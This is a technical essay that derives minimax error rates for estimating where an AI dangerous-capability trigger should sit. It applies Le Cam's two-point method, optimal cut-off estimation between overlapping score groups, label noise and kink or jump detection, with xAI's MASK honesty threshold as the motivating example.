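# Can evaluation samples locate a dangerous-capability threshold faster than n^(-1/3)?

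## The question and the statistical tools

In AI safety policy, a trigger is a measured value at which a developer or regulator must act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding a model. xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, set an unusually simple one in August 2025. The framework that xAI (2025) published that month covers malicious use and loss of control, and it made a model's release conditional on its score on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty. A critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the condition as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI (2026) published a newer framework in June 2026, so the 0.50 threshold may no longer be in force.

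A trigger usually stands in for something harder to measure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the evaluation group METR, describes capability thresholds as the points at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and call for new mitigations. A capability threshold is therefore a fact about ability and danger, and the trigger is somebody's attempt to mark it on a scale of test scores, task lengths or estimated harm. (MASK measures honesty and not ability, but a line at 0.50 raises the same statistical questions on either scale.)

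Such a line involves two tasks. The first is to decide whether a given model lies above it. Here n, the number of independent observations, is the number of test items. The chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with n, so the task is fairly easy unless the model's true rate is very close to the line. If the line is at 0.50, a model whose true rate is 0.40 will score at or above it by chance about 3% of the time on 100 independent items, and less than once in 100,000 times on 500.

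The other task is to learn from data where the line should be, and so whether 0.50 is a better choice than 0.30 or 0.65. Running more test items on one model cannot settle this. It requires observations that connect scores with consequences, such as models, trial participants or incidents, each with a score and an outcome. From these one can estimate the score at which the balance of benefit and harm reverses. A "kink in the value of the best decision" is the point where the best action switches, for instance from releasing a model to withholding it. The LessWrong post's main complaint about the MASK line is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That complaint belongs to this second task, because it would still apply if xAI measured the dishonesty rate to four decimal places.

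One classic version of the second task is finding the best cut-off between two overlapping groups of scores. Statisticians have proved that no method for doing this has a worst-case error that shrinks faster than n^(-1/3), while the error of an ordinary average shrinks at n^(-1/2). Whether the slower rate applies to a dangerous-capability threshold depends on what is unknown about the curves near it, and answering that requires a few tools from mathematical statistics.

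### Worst-case error and rate

A world is a full description of how the observations arise. Each world P determines the probability distribution of an observation and the right answer T(P), such as a pass rate or the best place for a trigger. A method is any rule that turns n observations into an estimate of T(P). Its error in a world P is the expected absolute difference between the estimate and T(P).

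No method is best in every world, since even a rule that ignores the data and always estimates 0.50 is perfect when the right answer is 0.50. Statisticians therefore compare methods by their largest error over a stated class of possible worlds. The smallest value that any method can achieve for this largest error is called the worst-case error, or minimax error, for that class. Adding worlds to the class can raise the minimax error but never lower it, while an assumption that excludes some worlds can lower it, sometimes by a great deal. The minimax error is not a forecast, because a sensible method may do much better in the actual world than its guarantee.

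The rate is how fast the worst-case error shrinks as n grows. Halving the error takes 4 times the data at n^(-1/2) and 8 times at n^(-1/3). Cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times the data at the faster rate and 1,000 times at the slower one.

| n | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/3) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.215 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 4.6 |

The slower rate needs about 31,600 observations to match the error that the faster rate reaches with 1,000. These figures leave out the constant that multiplies the rate, which depends on the units of the scale and on how noisy the observations are. With 100 observations, a large constant can easily matter more than the exponent, so the table shows how error changes with n but is a poor guide to how large the error is.

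### The two-point method

To prove that no method, including those not yet invented, can beat a certain rate, Lucien Le Cam looked for two possible worlds that have different right answers but are almost impossible to distinguish using n observations. Since no method can reliably distinguish them, every method must do badly in at least one.

The argument takes only a few lines. Let the right answers in worlds P and Q differ by Δ. Whatever estimate t a method returns, its distances to the two answers add up to at least Δ. Write p and q for the probability densities of the whole data set, all n observations together. The larger of the method's two expected errors is at least their average, so

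worst-case error ≥ ½ ∫ ( |t − T(P)| p + |t − T(Q)| q )

≥ ½ ∫ ( |t − T(P)| + |t − T(Q)| ) min(p, q)

≥ (Δ/2) ∫ min(p, q) = (Δ/2)(1 − TV).

The second line replaces each density with the smaller of the two, which cannot increase the total. In the last line, TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two worlds' probabilities for any one event. It is 0 when the worlds are identical and 1 when their data never overlap, and the overlap ∫ min(p, q) equals 1 − TV. *Le Cam's two-point method* (Han, 2021) gives the bound in the same form for any measure of loss under which no single answer is good in both worlds.

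The factor ½(1 − TV) is the lowest error probability that any observer can achieve when guessing whether data came from P or Q, if a fair coin toss decided between the two. *Lecture Notes 27*, from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, contains a short proof. The two-point bound is therefore the gap between the answers under P and Q, multiplied by the best observer's probability of confusing P with Q.

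What remains is to compute TV for n observations, and TV behaves awkwardly there: knowing it for one observation does not give it exactly for a hundred. The Hellinger distance avoids the difficulty. For a single observation with densities p and q, its square is

H²(P, Q) = 1 − ∫ √(p q).

Graham and Rotnitzky (2026), in *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, scale it the same way. Many other texts, the Carnegie Mellon notes among them, use twice this value, which changes constants but no rates. The joint density of independent observations is a product, so the integral for n observations is the one-observation integral multiplied by itself n times:

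1 − H²(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) = (1 − H²(P, Q))ⁿ.

To get back to total variation, note that p q = min(p, q) × max(p, q), and that the integrals of the minimum and the maximum are 1 − TV and 1 + TV. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ∫ √(p q) ≤ √(1 − TV²). Rearranging, and applying the result to n observations,

TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ √( 1 − (1 − H²(P, Q))^(2n) ) ≤ √( 2n H²(P, Q) ).

The right-hand version is slightly looser but much easier to work with. It shows that if H² stays fixed while n grows, the chance of confusing the two worlds falls at least as fast as e^(−nH²), so the pair soon stops yielding a useful bound. The lecture notes *Le Cam's method* show that, as n grows, TV tends to 0 if H² shrinks faster than 1/n and to 1 if it shrinks more slowly. The useful pairs therefore have H² of order 1/n, which means the two worlds must move closer together as the sample grows.

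### A pass rate near one half

Take a model that passes each item of a test independently with the same unknown probability, and compare a world where that probability is 0.50 with one where it is 0.50 + Δ. An item has two outcomes, so the integral becomes a sum of two terms:

1 − H² = √(0.50 (0.50 + Δ)) + √(0.50 (0.50 − Δ)) = ½ ( √(1 + 2Δ) + √(1 − 2Δ) ) ≈ 1 − Δ²/2.

The squared Hellinger distance is thus about Δ²/2. In an example with 100 items and Δ = 0.05, the two pass rates are 0.50 and 0.55.

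- For one item, H² = 0.001254.
- For 100 items, 1 − H² becomes 0.998746 to the power 100, which is 0.882.
- Total variation is then at most √(1 − 0.882²) = 0.471.
- The two-point bound is (0.05/2) × (1 − 0.471) = 0.0132.

No method of analysing 100 items can guarantee an expected error below 1.3 percentage points. Any rule for guessing between the two pass rates from the results will be wrong at least 26% of the time on average, and a direct calculation gives an error rate of about 31% for the best rule.

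The gap of 0.05 was chosen because much larger or smaller gaps give weaker bounds. With Δ = 0.20 the two answers lie far apart, but 100 items nearly always distinguish the two worlds, and the bound drops to 0.0007. With Δ = 0.01 the items can barely distinguish them, but mistaking one for the other produces only a small error, and the bound is 0.0045. For general n, the looser inequality gives approximately TV ≤ Δ√n, so the bound is (Δ/2)(1 − Δ√n). This is largest at Δ = 1/(2√n), where it equals 1/(8√n). At n = 100 that is 0.0125, a little below the figure above because the inequality is looser. At n = 10,000 it is 0.00125, so a hundred times the data divides the bound by ten, which is the rate n^(-1/2).

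The observed share of passes has an expected error of about 0.40/√n when the true pass rate is near one half, or 4.0 percentage points on 100 items. The best achievable error lies between 0.125/√n and 0.40/√n, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with a constant known to within a factor of about three.

### From Hellinger distance to a rate

The pass-rate calculation works for any problem in which the Hellinger distance between the two worlds follows a power of the gap Δ. Suppose H² grows like c Δ^r for small Δ, with c a constant. Choosing Δ = (1/(8cn))^(1/r) gives 2nH² = ¼, so TV is at most ½ and the worst-case error is at least Δ/4. The two-point bound therefore has rate n^(-1/r).

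A larger r means a slower rate, because two possible answers can then be further apart before the data can distinguish them. The pass rate has r = 2. Oechtering's *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning* works through one example with r below 2 and one with r above 2. In the first, the observations are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 whose starting point is unknown. Shifting the interval by Δ leaves an overlap of 1 − Δ, so H² equals Δ, r is 1, and the rate is n^(-1). The smallest observation attains that rate because it approaches the interval's sharp lower edge much faster than an average could.

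Oechtering's other example is estimating the height of a density at a single point when only a limit on the density's slope is known. To change the height by Δ, an adversary adds a small triangular bump there and removes the same amount next to it. The slope limit allows a bump as narrow as order Δ. The squared change is of order Δ² over a width of order Δ, so H² is of order Δ³, r is 3, and the rate is n^(-1/3). Only the few observations that fall within the bump carry information about it, and their number falls as the bump shrinks. The same exponent appears in the cut-off problem for a related reason.

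### The modulus of continuity, and when two points are enough

Choosing the pair of worlds takes skill, and Han calls it the key difficulty. Han's example is estimating the entropy (the average unpredictability) of a distribution over k symbols. The natural first pair perturbs a uniform distribution by moving a little probability between neighbouring symbols. The entropy then changes only with the square of the perturbation, so the lower bound on the error is of order 1/n. A less obvious pair starts from a distribution that puts half its weight on one symbol, and gives a far larger bound of (log k)/√n. Both bounds are valid, but the first is weak. Failing to find a pair that gives n^(-1/3) is therefore no evidence that n^(-1/2) is achievable.

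David Donoho and Richard Liu defined the modulus of continuity, ω(ε), as the largest gap |T(P) − T(Q)| between the right answers of any two worlds in the class whose Hellinger distance is at most ε. It measures how much the answer can change when the distribution of the data barely changes. At ε of order n^(-1/2), it gives the best two-point bound, up to constants. If the smallest H² for a gap Δ grows like Δ^r, then ω(ε) grows like ε^(2/r), so ω(n^(-1/2)) is of order n^(-1/r).

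This lower bound holds for every class and every target. *Geometrizing Rates of Convergence, II* (Donoho and Liu, 1991) gives a converse. If the class is convex and the target is linear, some method attains the bound up to constants, so the hardest pair of worlds is about as hard as the whole problem. A class is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and a target is linear if the right answer for a mixture is the same mixture of the right answers. Under similar conditions, *Geometrizing rates of convergence under local differential privacy constraints* (Rohde and Steinberger, 2018) adds that no rate over a convex class is faster than n^(-1), the rate in the interval example.

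At the opposite extreme, the modulus may not shrink at all. Graham and Rotnitzky study a family of causal inference problems in which, under minimal assumptions, arbitrarily small changes in the data distribution can change the right answer by an arbitrarily large amount. No sample size then gives a reliable estimate across even a small neighbourhood of worlds. A uniform bound on one of the unknown functions restores continuity under some further regularity conditions, but it does not always restore the n^(-1/2) rate. The example is far from AI testing, but it shows how much a rate can depend on the assumptions.

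Polyanskiy and Wu (2019) sharpened the converse in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, and their general theory appeared in The Annals of Statistics in February 2026. They treat the search for the best pair as an optimisation problem and show that its dual is a search for the best estimator among those that apply a function to each observation and average the results. When the two problems have the same value, the estimator's error matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. This happens if the target is linear, the class is convex, and some technical compactness and continuity conditions hold. The pass rate easily meets these conditions. The smallest guaranteed mean squared error is then within a factor of about 7 of the squared modulus, so the root mean squared error is within a factor of about 2.6 of the modulus. (Their modulus measures distance by chi-squared divergence,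 but it agrees with the other modulus up to constants.)

A trigger learned from data is generally not a linear target, because it is the location of a best point, so the general theorems do not cover it. If the best trigger is a score of 40 in one world and 60 in another, the best trigger for an equal mixture of the two need not be 50. It could stay at 40 if much more is at stake in the first world. Donoho and Liu did extend their result to three nonlinear targets, including the mode, which is fairly similar to a trigger because it is the location of a density's peak. But each extension needed its own proof. For triggers, then, a pair of worlds can show that no method beats a given rate, but showing that the rate is attainable requires an actual method and an analysis of its error.

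I found no published bound of this kind on where to place an AI trigger, so the applications to AI in the following sections are new derivations from standard tools. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) is the closest related work. It uses a two-point argument to prove a limit on how well testing can estimate a model's risk after deployment.

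## The best cut-off between two overlapping groups of scores

A tester has a collection of past cases, each with a score between 0 and 1 and a label, dangerous or harmless, that was not derived from the score. Dangerous cases tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, so every cut-off misclassifies some cases. The tester wants the cut-off that would misclassify the fewest in the long run. *Optimal third root asymptotic bounds in the statistical estimation of thresholds* (Merkl and Mohammadi, 2007) proves that no method can locate this cut-off with a worst-case error that shrinks faster than n^(-1/3), where n is the number of labelled cases, not test items.

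Let f₊(x) be the density of dangerous scores multiplied by the share of all cases that are dangerous, and let f₋(x) be the same for harmless ones. Where f₊ is higher, a case with score x is more likely to be dangerous than not. If the curves cross only once, the best cut-off a is the crossing point. It is also the score at which the probability of danger,

η(x) = f₊(x) / (f₊(x) + f₋(x)),

passes one half.

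All the calculations below use one simple example. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of danger at score x is η(x) = ½ + b(x − ½) with b = 0.8, so it rises from 10% at the bottom of the scale to 90% at the top. Half of the cases are dangerous, and the best cut-off is 0.50.

The best cut-off depends on the mix of cases. If only a tenth of cases were dangerous, the odds of danger at every score would be nine times lower, and η would reach one half only at the very top of the scale. The rule with the fewest errors would then classify almost every case as harmless. If a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, the cut-off should be where η crosses a lower level, such as 10%. The statistical problem has the same form at any level that η crosses with a nonzero slope.

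Merkl and Mohammadi's class contains every world that meets these conditions:

- f₊ and f₋ have continuous derivatives.
- They cross exactly once, strictly between 0 and 1.
- They cross at an angle, so that f₊′(a) > f₋′(a).

The cases are independent random draws with correct labels. There are no other restrictions on the curves, so they need not be bell-shaped or logistic, and η need not rise everywhere.

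### The three theorems

The first theorem is the worst-case limit. Take any open set U of worlds in the class, meaning that around each of its members U also contains every world whose densities and slopes differ by less than some tolerance. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, for any method â_n and any δ up to ¼,

lim inf_{n→∞} sup_{P in U} Pr( |â_n − a(P)| > T n^(-1/3) ) ≥ δ, where T = c |log(11δ)|^(1/3).

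For δ below 1/11, solving the formula for δ shows that, in the worst world, the chance of an error above T n^(-1/3) is at least about (1/11) exp(−(T/c)³). The set U can be arbitrarily small, so a tester who already knew both curves and their slopes to within a tiny tolerance would face a smaller constant c but the same exponent of −1/3.

One might object that the worst world in this theorem can change with n, whereas a real tester faces a single world and keeps collecting data. Theorem 1.2 answers this by fixing the world first. If β_n grows faster than n^(1/3), then for any method

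sup_{P in U} lim sup_{n→∞} Pr( |â_n − a(P)| > 1/β_n ) ≥ ¼.

So for any method and any faster rate, there is a fixed world in U where the method misses that rate at least about a quarter of the time, at infinitely many sample sizes. This can't be extended to every large sample size, because even a method that ignores the data and cycles through possible answers will occasionally be right.

Theorem 1.3 shows where the fixed-world version stops. There is a family of methods â_{n,L}, with a tuning number L, such that around every world P and for every T > 0,

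lim_{L→∞} sup_{Q near P} lim sup_{n→∞} Pr( |â_{n,L} − a(Q)| > T n^(-1/3) ) = 0.

In a fixed world, a tester can make the constant in front of n^(-1/3) as small as they like by raising L, once n is large enough. The first theorem still holds because how large n must be depends on the world, and the tester does not know which world they are in.

### The lower bound, step by step

World P is the straight line of the example. World Q adds a small smooth bump to the probability of danger:

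η_P(x) = ½ + b(x − ½)

η_Q(x) = η_P(x) + bΔ cos²( πu/4 ), with u = (x − ½ + Δ)/Δ, wherever |u| ≤ 2.

The two curves are identical outside that range. The bump is bΔ high and 4Δ wide, and its top is level at x = ½ − Δ.

The bump moves the crossing by Δ, from x = ½ to x = ½ − Δ. At the new crossing the straight line equals ½ − bΔ and the bump adds bΔ, so the curve equals ½. The bump is at its top there and therefore flat, so the curve has slope b, as it did at the old crossing.

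**World Q stays in the class.** The bump joins the line smoothly at both ends. It is never steeper than πb/4, or about 0.79b, so η_Q rises everywhere and crosses one half only once. As Δ shrinks, the bump gets lower but no less steep. The class allows this because its only limit on how sharply the curves can bend is that their derivative must be continuous.

**H² is of order Δ³.** Scores have the same even spread in both worlds, so only the labels carry information. Near the crossing both probabilities are close to one half, and the pass-rate calculation showed that two such probabilities have a squared Hellinger distance of about half their squared difference. Averaging over scores gives

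H²(P, Q) ≈ ½ ∫ (η_Q − η_P)² dx = ½ × b²Δ² × (3/2)Δ = ¾ b²Δ³.

Two powers of Δ come from the height of the bump and the third from its width, as in the example of a density's height.

Setting 2nH² = ¼, as before, gives Δ = (6b²n)^(-1/3). The worst-case error is then at least Δ/4, or about 0.138 (b²n)^(-1/3). A slightly better choice of Δ raises the coefficient to 0.147.

With b = 0.8 and n = 1,000, a good choice is Δ = 0.06, so the two cut-offs are 0.50 and 0.44.

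- For one case, H² = 0.000104.
- For 1,000 cases, 1 − H² becomes 0.999896 to the power 1,000, which is 0.901.
- Total variation is at most √(1 − 0.901²) = 0.434.
- The two-point bound is (0.06/2) × (1 − 0.434) = 0.0170.

On a scale of 0 to 100, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1.7 points, because 1,000 cases are too few to tell world P from world Q reliably. About 240 of the cases have scores under the bump. On average, about 108 of these would be labeled dangerous in world P and about 114 in world Q, but chance alone moves the count by about 8 in either direction.

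Fitting a straight line to all 1,000 cases works very well in world P, where the average error is about 1.4 points. In world Q, the bump barely changes the fitted line, which puts the cut-off near 0.49 instead of 0.44, an error of about 5 points. To rely on the line, the tester would need a reason from outside the data to believe that the curve is straight.

A tighter prior limit on the slopes weakens the bound only slightly. If the bump's slope could be only a tenth as steep, the bump would have to be ten times as wide for the same height. H² would be ten times larger for a given Δ, and the bound would fall by a factor of 10^(1/3), or 2.15. (At n = 1,000 such a bump would not fit on the scale, so this applies to larger samples.)

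Merkl and Mohammadi use the same idea with a different measure of distance. They perturb the densities by order ε over an interval of width of order ε, leaving f₊ + f₋ unchanged, and show that the relative entropy (the average log-ratio of the two worlds' densities) is of order ε³. They report that the modulus of continuity for Hellinger distance is ω(ε) = ε^(2/3) up to constants, which gives n^(-1/3) at ε = n^(-1/2). Donoho and Liu's results do not cover a crossing point, so the matching upper bound needs its own proof.

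### A method that reaches n^(-1/3)

The obvious method does reach it. This method tries every possible cut-off, counts the errors each one makes in the sample, and keeps the one with the fewest. Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005), in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*, briefly explain why this works, based on a general argument by Kim and Pollard. In the running example, the explanation goes as follows.

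Compare the true best cut-off with another one at distance d. The rival's long-run error rate is higher by bd². But the sample comparison between the two depends only on the cases with scores between them, about nd in number, and the noise in the difference of their sample error rates is about √(nd)/n = √(d/n). The rival can win by luck as long as the noise is at least as large as the true disadvantage:

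bd² ≲ √(d/n), and therefore d ≲ (b²n)^(-1/3).

The lower bound contains the same combination, b²n. When scores are not evenly spread, it becomes b²gn, where g is the density of scores at the crossing. A thousand cases help little if nearly all of them lie far from the cut-off. With g = 0.1, the error would be 2.15 times as large as with evenly spread scores.

Mohammadi and van de Geer also derived the distribution of the error in large samples. With one cut-off, the error is (b²gn)^(-1/3) times a variable that follows Chernoff's distribution. Groeneboom and Wellner (2001) tabulated this distribution in *Computing Chernoff's Distribution*. The variable's average absolute value is 0.413, and it lies between −0.998 and 0.998 with probability 95%. For the example, these figures give the following errors in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

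| Labelled cases n | No method can guarantee less than | Average error of the fewest-errors method | 95% of its errors are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

The last two columns are large-sample approximations and are probably rough at n = 100. Even so, the first row is discouraging, because a cut-off estimated from 100 models could plausibly land anywhere in the middle half of the scale. A data set of 100 models with trustworthy danger labels would already be unusually rich.

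The lower bound and the simple method differ by a factor of about 2.8, and part of that gap can be closed. The refined method in Theorem 1.3 splits the data into halves and uses the first to find a rough cut-off by counting errors. From the second half it keeps only the cases within about L n^(-1/3) of that cut-off, codes their labels as +1 and −1, fits a straight line to them, and takes the score at which the line crosses zero. The number of cases in this window grows like L n^(2/3), so the noise in the fitted crossing is of order n^(-1/3)/√L. A differentiable curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, and the window shrinks as n grows, so for a fixed distribution the error from fitting a straight line eventually becomes negligible compared with the noise.

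The refined method fails on a bump whose width is matched to the current sample size, because a window several times wider than the bump averages it away. Merkl and Mohammadi recommend the method where their smoothness conditions seem reasonable, but warn against using a very large L at any given n. Improving the exponent requires a stronger assumption, such as a smoother curve.

### The error rate suffers much less than the location

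A misplaced cut-off matters because of the cases it misclassifies, and their number shrinks faster than the location error. If the chosen cut-off is α and the best one is a, the excess error rate is

∫_a^α (f₊ − f₋) dx,

which in the running example equals b(α − a)². The square appears because two things shrink together. Fewer cases lie between α and a as they approach each other, and those cases are also closer to being a coin toss, so it matters less which side of the line they fall on. Merkl and Mohammadi prove that, near the crossing, the excess always lies between two constant multiples of (α − a)². Each of their three theorems therefore has a corollary for the excess error rate, with n^(-2/3) in place of n^(-1/3).

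In the example, the best possible cut-off misclassifies 30% of cases because the groups overlap so much. With 1,000 labelled cases, the fewest-errors method raises that error rate by only about 0.28 percentage points on average, although its cut-off is typically wrong by nearly five score points. A tester could hardly detect this increase, because an error rate measured on 1,000 fresh cases has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, five times as large.

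So a poorly located trigger can still sort cases almost as well as the best one. This should reassure a developer who wants few wrong decisions. It is less reassuring to a regulator who must write one number into a rule and defend it, since 0.45 and 0.55 would perform almost equally well in any data set of realistic size.

### Where evaluation scores depart from the assumptions

The independence of models' scores is doubtful, because successive models from one developer share data and training methods, and fine-tuned versions of a model share nearly everything. *Local M-estimation with Discontinuous Criterion for Dependent and Limited Observations* (Seo and Otsu, 2016) shows that a broad family of cube-root estimators keeps its rate when the observations form a sequence whose dependence decays exponentially fast. Seo and Otsu add that the analysis is very different when the dependence decays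 more slowly.

Model families do not obviously fit even the favourable case. If 1,000 cases consist of 100 families of ten near-copies, they carry roughly the information of 100 cases, and the average error in the table rises from 4.8 points back to 10.3. If every case descends from the same three base models, the dependence never dies out. Testing more descendants tells the tester more about those three models but very little about a fourth, so part of the error, the bias floor, remains however many cases the tester adds.

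Wrong labels do either mild or severe damage, depending on the kind of mistake. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, write ρ₁ for the chance that a truly dangerous case carries the wrong label and ρ₀ for the same chance in a harmless case. The recorded labels then follow the curve

η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − η(x))ρ₀.

If labels in both groups have the same chance ρ of being wrong, and ρ is below one half, then η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½). The crossing stays in the same place, but the slope there is smaller. With 10% of labels wrong in each group, the location error grows by about 16%, as much as if the tester had lost 36% of the cases.

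If labellers make one kind of mistake more often than the other, the point where the recorded curve crosses one half moves. Suppose they overlook one dangerous case in five and never raise a false alarm, which seems plausible when danger is hard to elicit. The recorded curve then crosses one half where the true probability of danger is 0.625, and the apparent best cut-off in the example is 0.656 instead of 0.50. The cut-off is too permissive by almost 16 points, more than three times the average sampling error at n = 1,000, and collecting more samples does not reduce this error.

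A tester who knew ρ₁ and ρ₀ could correct for this, but they are usually unknown. Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* that the data alone cannot then identify the best cut-off unless the two groups are equally common, in which case reweighting the recorded labels recovers it. The running example meets this condition because half of its cases are truly dangerous, but the tester would have to know that already and could not confirm it from noisy labels.

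The two-point method gives a lower bound on the error that wrong labels can cause. In one world, labellers miss a fifth of dangerous cases and the true cut-off is 0.50. In another, every label is correct, only 40% of cases are dangerous, and the true cut-off is 0.656. Both worlds produce the same distribution of scores and recorded labels, so the total variation distance between them is zero for every n, and the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the cut-offs, or 0.078. For dangerous-capability scores, this looks to me like the most serious departure from the theorem, because evaluators find the true labels hard to establish.

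The curves may also cross more than once. For example, if developers put their strongest safeguards on their highest-scoring models, recorded danger could rise above one half and then fall below it again near the top of the scale. Mohammadi and van de Geer analyse the search for a single cut-off in this situation. If dangerous cases outnumber harmless ones above the first crossing, the best single cut-off is that crossing, and the fewest-errors method still finds it at rate n^(-1/3). If harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones there, the best single cut-off is the top of the scale, which means never triggering.

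When a cut-off in the middle of the scale and one at the end have nearly equal error rates, shifting the balance by an amount of order n^(-1/2) can change which is best. Such a shift is nearly undetectable with n cases, so the worst-case location error does not shrink as n grows, though choosing the wrong cut-off raises the error rate only by order n^(-1/2). Looking for two cut-offs instead of one removes the difficulty, and the method finds each crossing at rate n^(-1/3).

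The rate also depends on how sharply the two curves cross. Mohammadi and van de Geer assume that the gap between f₊ and f₋ grows at least like |x − a|^κ near the crossing, and obtain a location error of order n^(-1/(1+2κ)). An ordinary crossing has κ = 1 and gives n^(-1/3). If the probability of danger jumps across one half, κ is 0 and the rate improves to n^(-1). If the probability flattens out as it crosses one half, as a cubic does, κ is 3 and the rate drops to n^(-1/7), so halving the error takes 128 times as much data.

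Test scores come in steps. A 20-item test can give only 21 different scores, and two cut-offs between the same neighbouring scores are the same rule. Tang, Banerjee and Kosorok (2012), in *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid*, analyse such steps in a related problem, estimating the height of a rising probability curve at one point. When the steps are much wider than n^(-1/3), the estimate behaves like an ordinary average at each step. When they are much narrower, it has cube-root behaviour. At n = 1,000 the dividing line is of the order of 0.1, so neither approximation is clearly right for a 20-item test, which has steps of 0.05. If the set of possible scores stays fixed as the number of cases grows, finding the best cut-off eventually becomes a choice from a short list, and the chance of choosing wrongly falls exponentially unless two options are exactly tied.

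## The break in a two-piece straight line

The best cut-off between two groups lies where a smooth curve crosses a given level. A capability threshold might instead be a break in the curve. Harm could stay near zero up to some score and then begin to rise. This break is a kink, where the slope changes suddenly but the height is continuous. Or harm could increase suddenly at the score where models first complete a dangerous task from start to finish. This break is a jump, where the height itself changes suddenly.

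Chen (2020), in *Jump or kink*, studied the simplest curve with a break, a straight line that changes once. The tester takes n noisy measurements at evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1:

Y_i = f(x_i) + σε_i, with x_i = i/(n + 1).

The errors ε_i are independent standard normal variables, and σ scales the noise. The curve f follows one line up to an unknown break τ and another line after it. Five numbers determine f: τ, the heights just before and just after τ, and the two slopes. Chen assumes that τ is not too close to either end, and that the height or the slope changes by at least some fixed amount δ at the break. If the slope changes by at least δ, the height may therefore jump by any amount, however small.

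Chen proves that, because of the small jumps, the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than n^(-1/3). This is slower than the n^(-1/2) rate for estimating a pass rate, even though there are only five unknowns.

### Three pairs of lines

For normal noise, the Hellinger distance between two curves depends on the integrated squared difference between them, I = ∫(f_P − f_Q)² dx:

1 − H²(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≈ exp( −nI / (8σ²) ).

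A pair is useful for a two-point bound when I is of order 1/n. Chen compares three pairs, each with one break at ½ and the other at ½ + Δ.

Take first a kink that may come with a small jump. World P is the curve |x − ½|, which falls with slope −1 and then rises with slope 1. In world Q the falling line runs on to ½ + Δ and then jumps up by 2Δ to join the same rising line. The curves differ only between the two breaks, where the gap grows from 0 to 2Δ:

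I = ∫₀^Δ (2u)² du = (4/3)Δ³.

Now rule out jumps. The curve in world Q has to turn at ½ + Δ without leaving the page, so its rising line stays 2Δ below the old one all the way to the end of the scale:

I = (4/3)Δ³ + 4Δ²(½ − Δ) ≈ 2Δ².

Chen also shows that no other continuous choice of Q, with different heights or slopes, brings I below order Δ².

In the last pair, the line jumps by 1 at ½ in world P and by 1 + 2Δ at ½ + Δ in world Q. The curves differ by at least 1 over an interval of width Δ, so I ≈ Δ.

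The exponent of Δ determines the rate, as it did for the pass rate and the cut-off. The last column of the table below gives the bounds for n = 1,000 and σ = 0.5, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Break | I | Worst-case rate | No method can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kink, perhaps with a small jump | (4/3)Δ³ | n^(-1/3) | 1.5 |
| Kink with no jump | 2Δ² | n^(-1/2) | 0.3 |
| Jump of at least a fixed size | Δ | n^(-1) | 0.05 |

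The bound for a jump comes from the 0.1-point spacing of the measurements, since moving the jump between two neighbours changes none of them. The other two bounds are somewhat weak because Chen chose the pairs for their rates, not their constants. Placing the two breaks on either side of the kink raises the first of these bounds to 2.4 points, and letting the slopes adjust raises the second to about 0.9.

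The same kink in the same data is harder to locate when the fitted line may have a small jump, because fewer measurements help locate it. If the two pieces have to meet, moving the fitted kink away from the true one shifts or tilts a whole piece, so even measurements far from the kink count as evidence against the move. If a jump is allowed, the first piece can continue past the true kink and then jump back to the second. Only the measurements between the true kink and the jump are then evidence of the error. There are few of them, and the gap between the fitted and true lines is small there.

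When ordinary least squares fits the two lines without requiring them to meet, its error in locating the break shrinks as n^(-1/3). Even if the tester knows both lines and only has to find the break between them, misplacing it by d raises the expected sum of squared errors by (4/3)nd³ when σ = 0.5. The noise in that comparison has a standard deviation equal to the square root of this increase. With 1,000 measurements, misplacing the break by 9 points therefore raises the expected sum by only one standard deviation of the noise. If the tester knows that the lines meet, fitting them jointly gives an average error of about 0.80/√n for this curve in large samples, or 2.5 points at n = 1,000.

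Continuity helps only through measurements beyond the kink, so it is of little use to someone who must raise an alarm as the data arrive. *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression* (Hüselitz, Li and Munk, 2025) analyses that case, with n as the number of measurements per unit of time. The optimal rates are log(n)/n for a jump and (log(n)/n)^(1/3) for a kink. *Change-point estimation from indirect observations* (Goldenshluger, Juditsky and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1995 result by Freidlin and Korostelev that gives the same kink rate when only the slope changes. Someone monitoring AI progress for a break in the trend would thus be limited to the cube-root rate even if they could rule out jumps. At n = 1,000, the logarithm makes this rate 1.9 times n^(-1/3).

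### A fixed truth and a growing sample

The n^(-1/3) bound relies on a world Q whose jump shrinks as the sample grows. A pointwise rate instead describes how fast the error shrinks in one fixed world. Fixing the world first improves the exponent for the two-piece line, whereas for the best cut-off between two groups it improved only the constant in front of n^(-1/3).

Chen demonstrates this with a method that first fits the two lines by least squares, leaving the jump free. If the estimated jump is larger than n^(-1/6), the method keeps that fit. Otherwise it refits the lines so that they meet. When the true function has a kink but no jump, the estimated jump shrinks at about n^(-1/3), so it soon falls below the switching level and the method gains the accuracy of the joined fit. When the true function has a jump of any fixed size, the switching level eventually drops below it. The pointwise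 rate is therefore n^(-1/2) at every kink and n^(-1) at every jump. Statisticians call such a method super-efficient because, for some true functions, it converges faster than the worst-case rate over nearby functions.

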